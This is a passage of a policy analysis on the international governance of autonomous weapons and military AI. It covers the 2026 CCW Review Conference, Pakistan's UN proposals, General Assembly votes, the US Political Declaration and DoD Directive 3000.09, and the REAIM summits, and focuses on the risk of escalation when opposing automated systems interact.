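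The conference opened on 16 November and ended on Saturday 21 November, a day later than planned. The parties told the GGE to elaborate an instrument on LAWS in 2027 and 2028. After drafting it, the group is to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. "Elaborate" goes further than the earlier instruction to formulate elements, but the parties avoided committing to negotiate a treaty.

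According to Jurist, the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections, maintained that IHL already covers the technology, and cited its own earlier paper, which argued for balancing humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. A bloc of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the call for a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) judged the outcome less favourably.

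In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC urged states during the conference to preserve human control over the use of force. Afterwards, it regretted that they had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and objected that it would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC raised the same ban again on 3 December in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

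All these reactions were about whether the instrument will bind states and whether it will protect people from machines. The new mandate does not prevent a state from proposing a provision on encounters between opposing systems, though any other party could block it. The American idea of voluntary exchanges may be the easiest place to start. If governments extended the exchanges from their legal practice to how their weapons respond when challenged, rivals would learn something they could not learn from a legal review.

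## Pakistan's papers and the General Assembly

Pakistan raised escalation in the GGE in March 2023, but the group's rolling text of December 2025 still contained nothing on it. Pakistan kept raising the issue in other UN bodies, and over the same years the General Assembly passed its first resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI. The Assembly has neither the CCW's focus on IHL nor its consensus rule, so if those kept escalation out of the GGE's texts, the Assembly should cover it much better.

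### The proposal of 2023

The CCW's preamble lists détente, an end to the arms race and confidence among states as aims of the convention. Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) cites these aims to argue that the security effects of LAWS are "both relevant and essential" to the GGE's work. This is a good reply to delegates who thought security lay outside the group's remit. But a preamble imposes no duties, so those delegates could accept Pakistan's reading and still decline to draft anything.

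Pakistan argued that a country that fights with machines loses few soldiers, so its leaders may miscalculate, or start a war they would otherwise have avoided. Such weapons could also tempt a government to strike first. In a crisis, Pakistan warned, this could become "a spiral of reprisals, perpetuating or expanding the conflict". It also worried that states would use the weapons for secret killings abroad, and that the injured state would retaliate on another front. Pakistan had made part of this argument before in the First Committee, where it said that states whose own people were safe would use force more readily and provoke more retaliation.

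In this account, one government attacks because it expects few losses, another retaliates, and the first retaliates in turn. This spiral is feedback and could grow in the same way as the exchange between systems A and B, but leaders choose every step and may take days over it. Pakistan mentioned the speed of the weapons only as a reason why their behaviour is hard to predict, and did not describe opposing systems reacting to each other. It did accept that escalation can happen without a malfunction, since a weapon that works perfectly is more tempting to use than one that doesn't.

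Pakistan's remedy was a binding protocol to the CCW. It would ban weapons that use force without human control over the decision, along with weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, understand and explain. Other systems could be used only against objects that are military by nature, for a limited time and in a limited area with no civilians present. A person would have to be able to interrupt them at every stage. Pakistan considered national weapons reviews useful but insufficient, because other states cannot verify them. It also wanted confidence-building measures, but only as a supplement to binding rules.

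In the strait example, this protocol would do more than the limits the GGE later drafted. If both navies obeyed it, a person would control each side's decision to fire. Pakistan called verification a key ingredient of any binding rules, but it didn't explain how inspectors would check for human control. The rule about civilians could even make encounters between rival fleets more likely, because it would steer autonomous weapons away from cities and out to sea.

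The GGE took up little of this. The December 2025 text includes some limits like Pakistan's, such as the need to involve a person before a system significantly changes its mission. Other delegations and the ICRC also wanted such limits, so they are weak evidence of Pakistani influence. The text includes nothing like Pakistan's passages on surprise attack and reprisals. Pakistan also did not get its protocol at the Review Conference. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that governments had made no firm commitment to rein in the weapons.

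### Two nuclear-armed neighbours

Pakistan and India both have nuclear weapons and have fought several wars, and a missile can cross from one to the other in minutes. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Nobody died, and India later dismissed three officers for failing to follow procedure. The fault was entirely India's, and the incident did not escalate because Pakistan's leaders chose not to retaliate. An automated Pakistani response could have turned the accident into an exchange of fire.

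India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and both used drones and missiles. That autumn, Pakistan told the First Committee that one nuclear-armed state had used "autonomous loitering munitions and high-speed dual-capable missiles" against another. (A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and then dives into a target; a dual-capable missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead.) Pakistan did not name India or mention its own drones. The fighting showed that nuclear powers can use drones against each other, but it is much weaker evidence for a flash war, since both governments announced their main strikes as deliberate decisions and agreed to a ceasefire.

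Ahmed, Yaakub and Javed (2026) argue in *Escalation by Algorithm, Restraint by Architecture* that India is hurrying to adopt military AI, pointing to its display of drone swarms on Republic Day and its changes to procurement rules. They argue that Pakistan builds delay and human oversight into its systems by choice, not for lack of money or skill. Their evidence includes fifteen interviews with officers, engineers, academics and policy advisers connected to Pakistan's defence establishment. The article is therefore useful for understanding how Pakistani insiders see the rivalry, but a poor basis for deciding whether India is reckless or Pakistan is restrained by choice.

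Even if they are right, the restraint would not reassure India very much. Pakistan has no published national doctrine on military AI, so Ahmed and colleagues find the restraint in procurement manuals and working practices. They add that countries in Pakistan's position have reasons to be secretive, since they expect to be criticized more harshly for mistakes than great powers are. If Indian planners cannot see the delay in a Pakistani system, they have to prepare for the possibility that it has none.

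India has objected mainly that autonomous weapons should be discussed in the CCW and that a binding treaty would be premature. It voted against the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023 and abstained on the second in 2024. In September 2026 it still preferred deliberation to negotiation. These positions are compatible with believing that fast weapons are dangerous in a crisis, so India's votes are weak evidence of its view of the flash-war argument.

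A regional arrangement would be the natural way for India and Pakistan to deal with encounters between their military AI systems. In 2025 Pakistan asked the First Committee to revive regional conventional arms control, and invoked every state's equal right to security. In November 2026 Pakistan and Belarus put forward a resolution on regional arms control. The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026) reported that 180 states voted for it and only India and Israel voted against, with India citing cross-border security concerns. India also has a disputed border with China, a close military partner of Pakistan, and anything India told Pakistan about how its drones respond to a challenge could reach Beijing. Pakistan, the poorer of the two, has its own interest in the outcome, because limits on advanced weapons would probably constrain India more.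 That is a reason to examine the proposed limits carefully, but it does not affect whether the danger of escalation is real.

### A separate home for stability

Pakistan also raised the subject at the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva that negotiates arms-control treaties and includes all the nuclear-armed states. Pakistan told the First Committee that in 2023 it had presented a working paper to the Conference, in which it asked for a new agenda item on what military AI means for security and stability. It was still arguing for the item in 2025.

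The fullest version of Pakistan's argument is its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, who had asked governments for their views on military AI. Pakistan no longer relied mainly on the idea that machines make war too easy. It listed several other ways in which AI could cause escalation:

- Surveillance software could give a government false confidence that it can destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike.
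- Fighting at "machine speed" could leave leaders and diplomats too little time to contain a crisis.
- Commanders could trust a program's advice too readily, even when it is wrong.
- Early-warning systems could malfunction, or an enemy could feed them false data.
- Automated responses in a tense region could draw conventional and nuclear forces into the same crisis.

The last item comes closest to a flash war. Pakistan wrote that "automating responses in volatile, high-stakes scenarios" could harm strategic stability. Elsewhere it referred to "automated or accidental escalation", which seemed to distinguish the two, and it put malfunctions under a separate heading, as ICRAC had done in 2015. It therefore clearly thought that working systems could cause escalation too. However, Pakistan did not say that these systems might be responding to other machines, and its warning would apply equally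 to an automated air-defence battery facing a crewed bomber.

Pakistan proposed a task for each of four UN forums. The Conference on Disarmament would deal with strategic risks, above all nuclear ones. States could promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control, ban the use of AI to attack nuclear command systems or corrupt their data, and restrain AI capabilities that could set off pre-emptive strikes. The UN Disarmament Commission, where all members deliberate, would write guidelines on global and regional confidence-building measures. The First Committee would receive regular reports and keep a catalogue of military AI based on information states volunteered, which might lead to a formal register. The GGE would continue with humanitarian, ethical and legal questions.

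This is a better answer to the third question than Pakistan gave in 2023. The ban on attacking nuclear command systems is quite specific, and each side would gain from the other's compliance, but it is aimed at deliberate attacks. The regional guidelines could cover unintended encounters, for instance by setting how far drones would stay from a border, though Pakistan did not specify what the guidelines would contain. A register would be less useful for this purpose if governments listed their systems without describing how those systems react.

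In 2023 Pakistan insisted that security was essential to the GGE's work. In 2025 it agreed with critics that the CCW talks had paid "insufficient and declining attention" to security, and concluded that other bodies should supplement the talks. Dividing the work this way was a realistic response to years of little progress, but it also made it easier for a GGE delegate to say that escalation should be dealt with elsewhere.

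Pakistan wanted to give that job to the Conference on Disarmament, an even less promising place to negotiate. The Conference decides by consensus and has not completed a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. Pakistan itself has for years blocked talks there on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. In the submission, it praised consensus for protecting every state's vital security interests. India is also a member and could use the same rule to block anything Pakistan proposed.

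The First Committee statement of October 2025 is much shorter and mostly concerns the loss of time for decisions. Pakistan told the committee that AI compresses decisions and "eliminates the space for crisis management and diplomacy". It then asked how a command system run by AI would react on detecting a high-speed missile. This question covers only one side of a flash war, in which a machine reacts to an incoming weapon. If the machine fires, what happens next depends on whether a person or another machine responds, which Pakistan didn't discuss. It called for the same strategy of using several forums, with military AI under the authority of the UN.

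### What the Assembly wrote about escalation

Many governments turned to the Assembly because CCW talks had stalled. In *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024), Human Rights Watch complained that a handful of major military powers had repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate a treaty in the CCW. Russia, however, said that the first draft resolution on autonomous weapons sought to undermine what states had built under the CCW. Its explanation of vote appears in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

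That first resolution, 78/241 of December 2023, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The second, 79/62 of December 2024, set up consultations in New York in 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) described them as the first talks on the subject to include all states. The committee approved a third resolution in 2025 and a fourth in 2026.

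| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 93% |
| Full Assembly, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 91% |
| First Committee, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 91% |
| Full Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 90% |
| First Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 92% |
| First Committee, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | 92% |

Support for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons has been high and nearly flat from the start. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* compares the 152 votes in favour in 2023 with the 166 a year later, but 17 more states took part in the second vote, and the share in favour fell slightly. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives one vote fewer than the committee recorded in 2023.

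The wording on escalation did change. In 2023 the Assembly listed an arms race, proliferation and a lower threshold for conflict among its concerns. The 2025 draft, which the United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (2025) prints in full, has a longer list that includes "miscalculations, lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts". The GGE never agreed on anything like this, so the wider forum did make progress. However, the sentence attributes these risks to "autonomous weapon systems" in general and does not indicate how they might cause a conflict to escalate.

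South Korea and the Netherlands put forward a separate resolution on military AI, number 79/239, in 2024. The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. It lists nearly the same risks as the resolution on weapons that choose targets. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, they include "miscalculation, lowering the threshold for conflict and escalation of conflict". The committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Because this resolution also covers systems as different as logistics programs and tools that advise generals, wording that fits both resolutions can't describe how the systems in either would start a fight.

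Pakistan had used the same three ideas in 2023, when it wrote that LAWS would increase miscalculation, lower the threshold for war "and thereby trigger conflict escalation". The similarity doesn't prove that the Assembly borrowed from Pakistan, because many governments and campaigners used such phrases. Pakistan's "thereby" made a causal argument, each step of which a critic could dispute, whereas the Assembly only listed the dangers. The 2025 paragraph doesn't mention surprise attack or a spiral of reprisals.

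The Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons (A/79/88) and 2025 report on military AI (A/80/78) collect the views of individual governments. Pakistan wrote its 2025 submission for the second report, so its warning about automated responses is on the UN's record, but the Assembly has never voted on it. The Secretary-General's own main demand on autonomous weapons was for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots noted that in 2023 he urged states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. In the 2025 draft on autonomous weapons, the committee noted his preference for banning some systems and regulating the rest, which states could do one weapon at a time.

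### Growing opposition to talks on military AI

The Assembly's second resolution on military AI passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5. The United States, which had voted for the first resolution, joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against the second. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation feared an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. An automatic transcript from the United Nations shows that the Netherlands had presented the draft as a step-by-step process with no fixed endpoint, which was unlikely to reassure a government worried about where the process would lead.

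The resolution the Americans opposed provided only for three days of discussion among member states in 2026, followed by a summary from the UN's disarmament office for the Assembly's autumn session. Such a meeting could be a good place to explain interaction effects to governments that had never considered them, but it could not easily settle how two rivals' weapons should behave when they meet. Neither rival would describe its software in front of nearly two hundred delegations. The Korean-Dutch resolution passed for a third year in the autumn of 2026, as the South Korean government announced in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026).

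The Assembly came closer to a concrete rule on nuclear weapons. In December 2025 it demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, for as long as nuclear weapons exist. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Support was 69 per cent, far below the figures for autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations, Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against.

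Six of those nine have nuclear weapons, which is every nuclear-armed state except China, India and Pakistan. Their opposition doesn't mean that they want computers to launch missiles, because a state can reject a demand from the Assembly and still follow the same practice at home. Britain, France and the United States had publicly promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions.

In a flash war, human control over nuclear forces could stop a clash between drones from leading automatically to a nuclear launch. But the demand for such control covers each country's own chain of command, and any government could meet it alone. It does not restrict the drones, so it does not address Pakistan's worry that automated conventional fighting could draw in nuclear forces.

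### How much the wider remit helped

The Assembly named escalation as a danger, which the GGE had not done, and did so by very large majorities. On the three questions, though, it went only a little further than the GGE. Its lists of dangers do not mention opposing systems. They neither limit escalation to malfunctions nor distinguish the two, so a government could endorse them while thinking only of faulty weapons. For measures that need both sides, the Assembly offered discussion among all its members, but rivals would need something much narrower.

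The lists come from preambles, where diplomats name concerns briefly and seldom explain them, so the lack of a theory of feedback there is unsurprising. The operative paragraphs, which set out what states should do, are a fairer test. In 2025 the committee used them to call for a comprehensive approach that included security, and for further exchanges between states. It then asked the parties to the CCW to complete their elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. Although 156 governments listed escalation as a concern, they returned the drafting to the CCW, which had left escalation out.

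The CCW's focus on IHL may explain why the word "escalation" was missing there, since the word appeared once governments met in the General Assembly, which does not share that focus. But the Assembly also left out the mechanism, in which two machines react to each other, and this weakens the case that the focus on IHL was the main obstacle. The consensus rule does not explain the omission either, because no single state could have vetoed a sentence in the Assembly. Sponsors who hope for 160 votes have good reason to choose uncontroversial wording, and the governments with the fastest weapons have little reason to volunteer details of how they work. A simpler explanation is that no government pressed hard for a sentence on the mechanism. Even Pakistan's papers of 2023 and 2025 stop short of describing it.

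The Assembly also divided the subject in a way that makes interactions between systems harder to see. When it asked for views on military AI in 2024, it told the Secretary-General to concentrate on areas other than LAWS, which already had their own resolution and report. Blanchard and Goussac think states may be missing a chance to align the two discussions, and they recommend that policy on autonomous weapons take account of risks shared with other military uses of AI. Flash war is one such risk. It could involve one country's autonomous coastal battery and another country's AI program advising an admiral who routinely approves its recommendations. The battery would fall under the talks on LAWS and the program under those on military AI, but an exchange between the two has no obvious place in either.

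## The US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

At the UN, an automated coastal battery and a program that advises an admiral fall under separate talks, but the Political Declaration covers both. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that its term "military AI capabilities" includes weapons, decision-support software, intelligence systems and even payroll. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the Declaration, and Chris Jenks advised the US Army on the law of war. The scope was broad enough that the drafters could have dealt with opposing systems in a sentence or two, but they didn't, probably because they started from rules the Pentagon had written for its own weapons.

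### From twelve measures to ten

The State Department issued the first version of the declaration on 16 February 2023, at the REAIM summit in The Hague. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve measures in that version. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, from November 2023, has ten. The drafters deleted the measure on nuclear weapons and moved the one on continued discussions to a separate list of commitments. The measures on bias, testing and well-defined uses barely changed. The table shows the main differences.

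| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | People stay in control of every critical step in a decision to use them | Deleted |
| Care by personnel | Includes appropriate levels of human judgment | No mention of human judgment |
| Senior oversight | Covers all high-consequence AI | "All" deleted; oversight should be effective and appropriate |
| Law | States ensure that they use AI only in line with their obligations | "Only" deleted; states also consider using AI to protect civilians |
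| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement principles | Armed forces adopt and implement the Declaration's own |
| Audits | Methods, data and design records are auditable | They are auditable by the state's own defence staff |
| Training | Users understand what a system can and cannot do | Training should also reduce automation bias |
| Safeguards | Systems can detect unintended consequences, and owners can switch them off | These abilities become examples of safeguards against failures |
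| Exports | Discussions should cover exports of military AI | Deleted |

On balance the changes loosened the text, although the additions on civilians and automation bias are improvements.

The nuclear measure was the most relevant to escalation. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* reported that it would keep AI out of any role in using nuclear weapons, but the measure's wording was narrower. A government could have used AI to analyse radar data as long as people controlled every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. "Informing" is useful because it covers the step at which leaders receive a warning program's alert about incoming missiles.

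Neither the State Department's launch statement nor Steene and Jenks's commentary gives a reason for the deletion. One plausible reason is that only three of the first 46 endorsers (the United States, Britain and France) had nuclear weapons, and those three had already made much the same promise in 2022. If so, the deletion changed little among the endorsers. However, the United States could no longer use the Declaration to ask China or Russia for the same promise.

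### When an owner would use the off switch

Under measure J, the final safeguard clause, states should reduce the risk of failures in their military AI. Its two examples of safeguards are the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and the ability to respond when a system shows "unintended behavior", for instance by disengaging or deactivating it.

Suppose a navy sends a drone to photograph its own harbour, and a navigation fault takes it towards a neighbour's naval base. The operator sees it leave its route and orders it home or shuts it down. The clause covers this case well because the navy can recognise the fault from its own screens, and a quick response may prevent a diplomatic incident.

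Suppose two countries share a border, and each has an automated air-defence network programmed to keep one more armed interceptor drone near the border than it counts on the other side. The first country has one drone on routine patrol, so the second launches two. The first goes to three, the second to four, and so on. If each side owns 50 interceptors, all 100 end up in the air. In a test against a target drone that did not react, either network would have launched two interceptors and stopped.

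An officer on either side would see a network that had counted the enemy correctly and responded as designed. The officer would have no unintended behaviour to correct and a strong reason to leave the network on, because switching it off would leave the border undefended against 50 armed drones. Even an officer who guessed what was happening would not know whether the other side would stand down too. A phone call between the two sides might settle that, but measure J does not include one.

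The clause's words "unintended consequences" could be read to cover this escalation, since neither government intended to put 100 drones in the air. Steene and Jenks give this reading some support, explaining that such consequences may result from lawful conduct. They also recommend fast automatic safeguards, citing space rockets that monitor themselves and self-destruct sooner than a person could react. An air force that read the clause this way might program its network to launch no more than six interceptors without an officer's approval. Like the GGE's limits, this cap would help even if only one side adopted it. But measure J presents its safeguards as remedies for failures, so an air force could comply fully without considering how its network would behave when facing another one. The February version left slightly more room for the broader reading, because it put the ability to detect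 unintended consequences first and mentioned failures only in a later sentence.

### The Pentagon rules behind the clause

The clause's wording comes from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020. Under the "Governable" principle, the department promised to build in "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The February 2023 declaration used the same words. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an account from the American Society of International Law, describes the Declaration as an international version of texts by the Pentagon and NATO.

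The concern with failures goes back to the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which aimed to minimise the probability and consequences of failures "that could lead to unintended engagements". The department's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept that aim and reprinted the 2020 principles.

Two people who have since shaped the debate about flash war worked on the directive. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version, and Horowitz, as a Pentagon official, had the task of updating it in 2022, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Given their involvement, the directive's omissions are better explained by its purpose, which is to tell a department's own staff what to do, than by ignorance of the problem.

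The definitions follow from that purpose. A failure is an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Causes include software errors, jamming, decoys, other enemy actions and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The interceptors in the example perform as designed, so they do not fail under this definition, even though meeting an unfamiliar enemy network could count as an unanticipated situation. If they then fired on the armed drones facing them, that would not be an unintended engagement either.

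Neither version of the directive mentions escalation or an adversary's autonomous systems. Adversaries appear mainly as people trying to defeat an American weapon. Under the 2023 version, weapons must function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. This demanding standard requires testers to consider how an opponent would react, but they are checking whether the weapon still works. A weapon that passes could still contribute to escalation as each side responds to the other.

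The directive's rules on testing come closer to addressing escalation between opposing AI systems. The 2012 version required analysis of unexpected "emergent behavior" caused by the effects of complex environments on autonomous systems, and the 2023 version still requires analysis of emergent behaviour. Officials must also watch for changes in the operational environment that call for more tests, which could include a rival's new air-defence network. Testers could use these provisions to run two reacting networks against each other, though the directive doesn't require it.

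The directive is weakest on the systems that would exchange attacks fastest. It doesn't apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, and it exempts many defensive systems from the review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding. In 2012 this exemption covered human-supervised systems that defended crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. In 2023 the Pentagon extended it to supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by firing on equipment. An American gun that automatically returned fire to protect a robotic patrol boat could therefore skip the senior review. It would still need tests, a legal review and an operator able to stop it, though the operator would have little time to do so.

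The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Such a need is most likely in a crisis, when an untested encounter between two forces would also be most dangerous. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and make its reviews transparent.

### Who joined

No government had publicly endorsed the Declaration by October 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsements on 1 November, and in mid-November the U.S. State Department (2023) named 46 endorsers, including the United States. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) put the total at 54 by March 2024.

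The first 46 states to endorse the declaration included 29 of NATO's 31 members at the time, all except Norway and Poland. Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and four African countries also joined, but no state from Latin America or South Asia did. China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran were missing. Analysts cited by Wang in the South China Morning Post thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options.

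The Declaration's relevance to flash war depends on whether both sides of a possible clash have joined. Japan had joined without China, South Korea without North Korea, and Armenia without Azerbaijan. The main exception was Greece and Türkiye, which had both joined and have disputed the waters and airspace of the Aegean for decades. They could have used the Declaration's meetings to discuss how their drones should operate near each other, but as NATO allies they already had other places to talk.

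The endorsers held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024. According to Akin Gump, 161 people from 60 countries attended, so at least six countries there had not yet endorsed. The meeting was more open than the endorsers-only format officials described to Blanchard and Goussac. Participants planned three working groups led by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) described a year-long effort to explore safety guardrails.

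### Good habits without rivals

The best argument for the Declaration is that it could spread good habits quickly. Armed forces that test their software, define its uses and train its operators will have fewer malfunctions. The Declaration had 46 endorsers nine months after its first version, while the GGE took three years to agree on a non-binding report. The United States, which has opposed a binding treaty in the CCW, wrote the Declaration itself.

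That would also help with flash war, since a malfunction can start an exchange, as A's single accidental shot did in the earlier illustration. If better testing halved the number of accidental shots, it would halve the number of exchanges that began that way, but the remaining exchanges would grow just as fast. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) made a similar case for the Declaration, warning that "even simple mistakes could cause escalation". The warning is right about mistakes, but it doesn't cover cases like that of the two air-defence networks, neither of which made a mistake.

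Critics considered the Declaration too weak. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) described it as a positive signal but an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked its commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in the UN talks. One of the campaign's officials also called it an attempt to undermine efforts towards a treaty. The later record gives little support to that charge, since Austria, Belgium and Ireland endorsed the Declaration in 2023 and were still in the bloc that led the call for a binding protocol at the Review Conference of 2026.

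The lack of verification is a more serious problem. Each endorser promises to release "appropriate information" about how it carries out the measures, and decides for itself what is appropriate. Steene and Jenks explain that the measure on audits is not meant to let anyone outside a state's defence establishment examine its systems. The measures mostly concern a state's own weapons, so an endorser that broke them would chiefly endanger its own forces and reputation. That gives it some reason to comply even without verification. Verification would matter more for a promise about how drones will behave near a border, because the neighbouring state would be relying on it.

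The drafters named no risk from interactions between opposing AI systems. The only mention of escalation came in an American fact sheet, quoted by Steene and Jenks, which suggested that AI could give leaders better information faster and so "help avoid unintended escalation". Horowitz has made the same argument, which is reasonable but concerns a benefit of AI rather than a risk.

The answer to the second question is also no for the Declaration itself, because measure J is about failures. Steene and Jenks's remark about lawful conduct goes a little further, but it concerns one state's system and its results.

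The declaration's endorsers promised to continue discussions among themselves and to encourage other countries to adopt its ten measures. None of these measures needs a rival's cooperation. The endorsers also agreed to refine the measures or add new ones, which gave them a way to fix this. They could have added a measure under which states test defensive systems against a reacting opponent and tell their neighbours how close a drone may come before those systems respond. This would have been useful only if the neighbours also joined.

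### The Declaration and the directive under Trump

The Declaration depended on the United States to call its meetings. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, ten months into the working groups' planned year. Just Security reported that the process stopped with the change of administration. In February 2026 the United States also declined to endorse the declaration of the A Coruña summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The Political Declaration has no expiry date, so the endorsers' promises still formally stand, but without meetings they have no regular way to compare practices or add measures.

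In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump then ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, and would then review the directive every year (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quoted the memorandum's instruction to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, warned against shortening tests or reducing commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The new version was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) joined the argument over definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

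Shorter tests would give testers less time to look for emergent behaviour and would probably lead to more malfunctions. Annual reviews could be an improvement, however. The Pentagon took more than ten years to revise the 2012 version, and rivals can change their software many times in that period. Officials could use a yearly review to ask which new foreign systems American weapons might meet.

Senators proposed putting parts of the directive into law. According to NOTUS, their bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its safety testing with Congress. The incident reports could give legislators early evidence of how American systems behave when they meet foreign ones, though they would cover only the American side.

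According to Small Wars Journal, one purpose of the annual reviews is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The two air-defence networks in the example would meet this requirement, since each would be following its own commanders' orders when the last of the 100 drones took off.

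## The REAIM summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The meetings under the Political Declaration stopped after the US administration changed. The REAIM summits depended less on the United States because the Netherlands and South Korea had started them. When the Government of the Netherlands (2022) invited proposals for the first summit, it left LAWS to "the appropriate fora" and addressed military uses of AI in general. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, also describes REAIM as an attempt to widen the discussion beyond the narrower CCW talks.

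The Government of the Netherlands' *Diverse programme international summit on artificial intelligence* (2023) said the two host countries were holding the first summit because military AI could lead to "a lack of human control or escalation of violence". When the CCW talks began nine years earlier, they had no session on security.

### Escalation in the three documents

The Call to Action from the summit in The Hague (REAIM, 2023) lists worldwide concerns about military AI in its preamble, including unreliable systems, unclear liability and "the risk of unintended escalation within the spectrum of armed force". None of the 25 numbered paragraphs that follow mentions escalation. The participants mostly agreed to exchange good practices and lessons about reducing risk, partly so that states would better understand each other's national policies.

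They also asked for human oversight "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This is close to the argument about speed, but it concerns people supervising their own side's machines. Another paragraph, unusually frank about rivalry, recognises that adopting AI too slowly may bring "a military disadvantage", while adopting it too early, without enough testing, may cause inadvertent harm. The proposed remedy is again to exchange lessons, but rivals hurrying to keep up with each other are unlikely to share the useful ones.

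The Blueprint for Action, from the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul, names several sources of risk: design flaws, unintended consequences such as those of biased data, deliberate misuse, and the interaction of AI "with the complex dynamics of global and regional conflicts and stability". It links the last of these to arms races, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. By listing design flaws separately, it acknowledges that escalation can have a cause other than a defect. The GGE, the General Assembly and the endorsers of the Political Declaration had not said this in any of their agreed texts.

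They did not explicitly mention the other side's AI systems. The "complex dynamics" of a conflict could include an opponent's AI, but also its crewed bombers or its elections. Scharre had told the CCW in 2015 that autonomous weapons could interact "with each other", and including that phrase would have made the reference clear.

The measures agreed in Seoul are much vaguer than the description of the problem. Participants encouraged confidence-building and "appropriate risk reduction measures" without giving an example of either, whereas they listed testing, certification, training and national oversight in some detail. They were more specific about nuclear weapons, agreeing that people should control all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. The United States had deleted the same wording from the Political Declaration ten months earlier, but it endorsed the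 Blueprint with it included.

REAIM participants at A Coruña produced the Pathways to Action, which called for a better shared understanding of risks that may arise "throughout the life cycles" of military AI, "including miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation".

### Escalation beside bias

Escalation differs from bias, loss of control and miscalculation because it takes two sides. Bias belongs to one system and its data, so an engineer can look for it in a laboratory, and it exists even if the system never faces an enemy. Loss of control usually means that a machine no longer responds to its operators, though the phrase could also describe a crisis that nobody controls. A single program or president can miscalculate.

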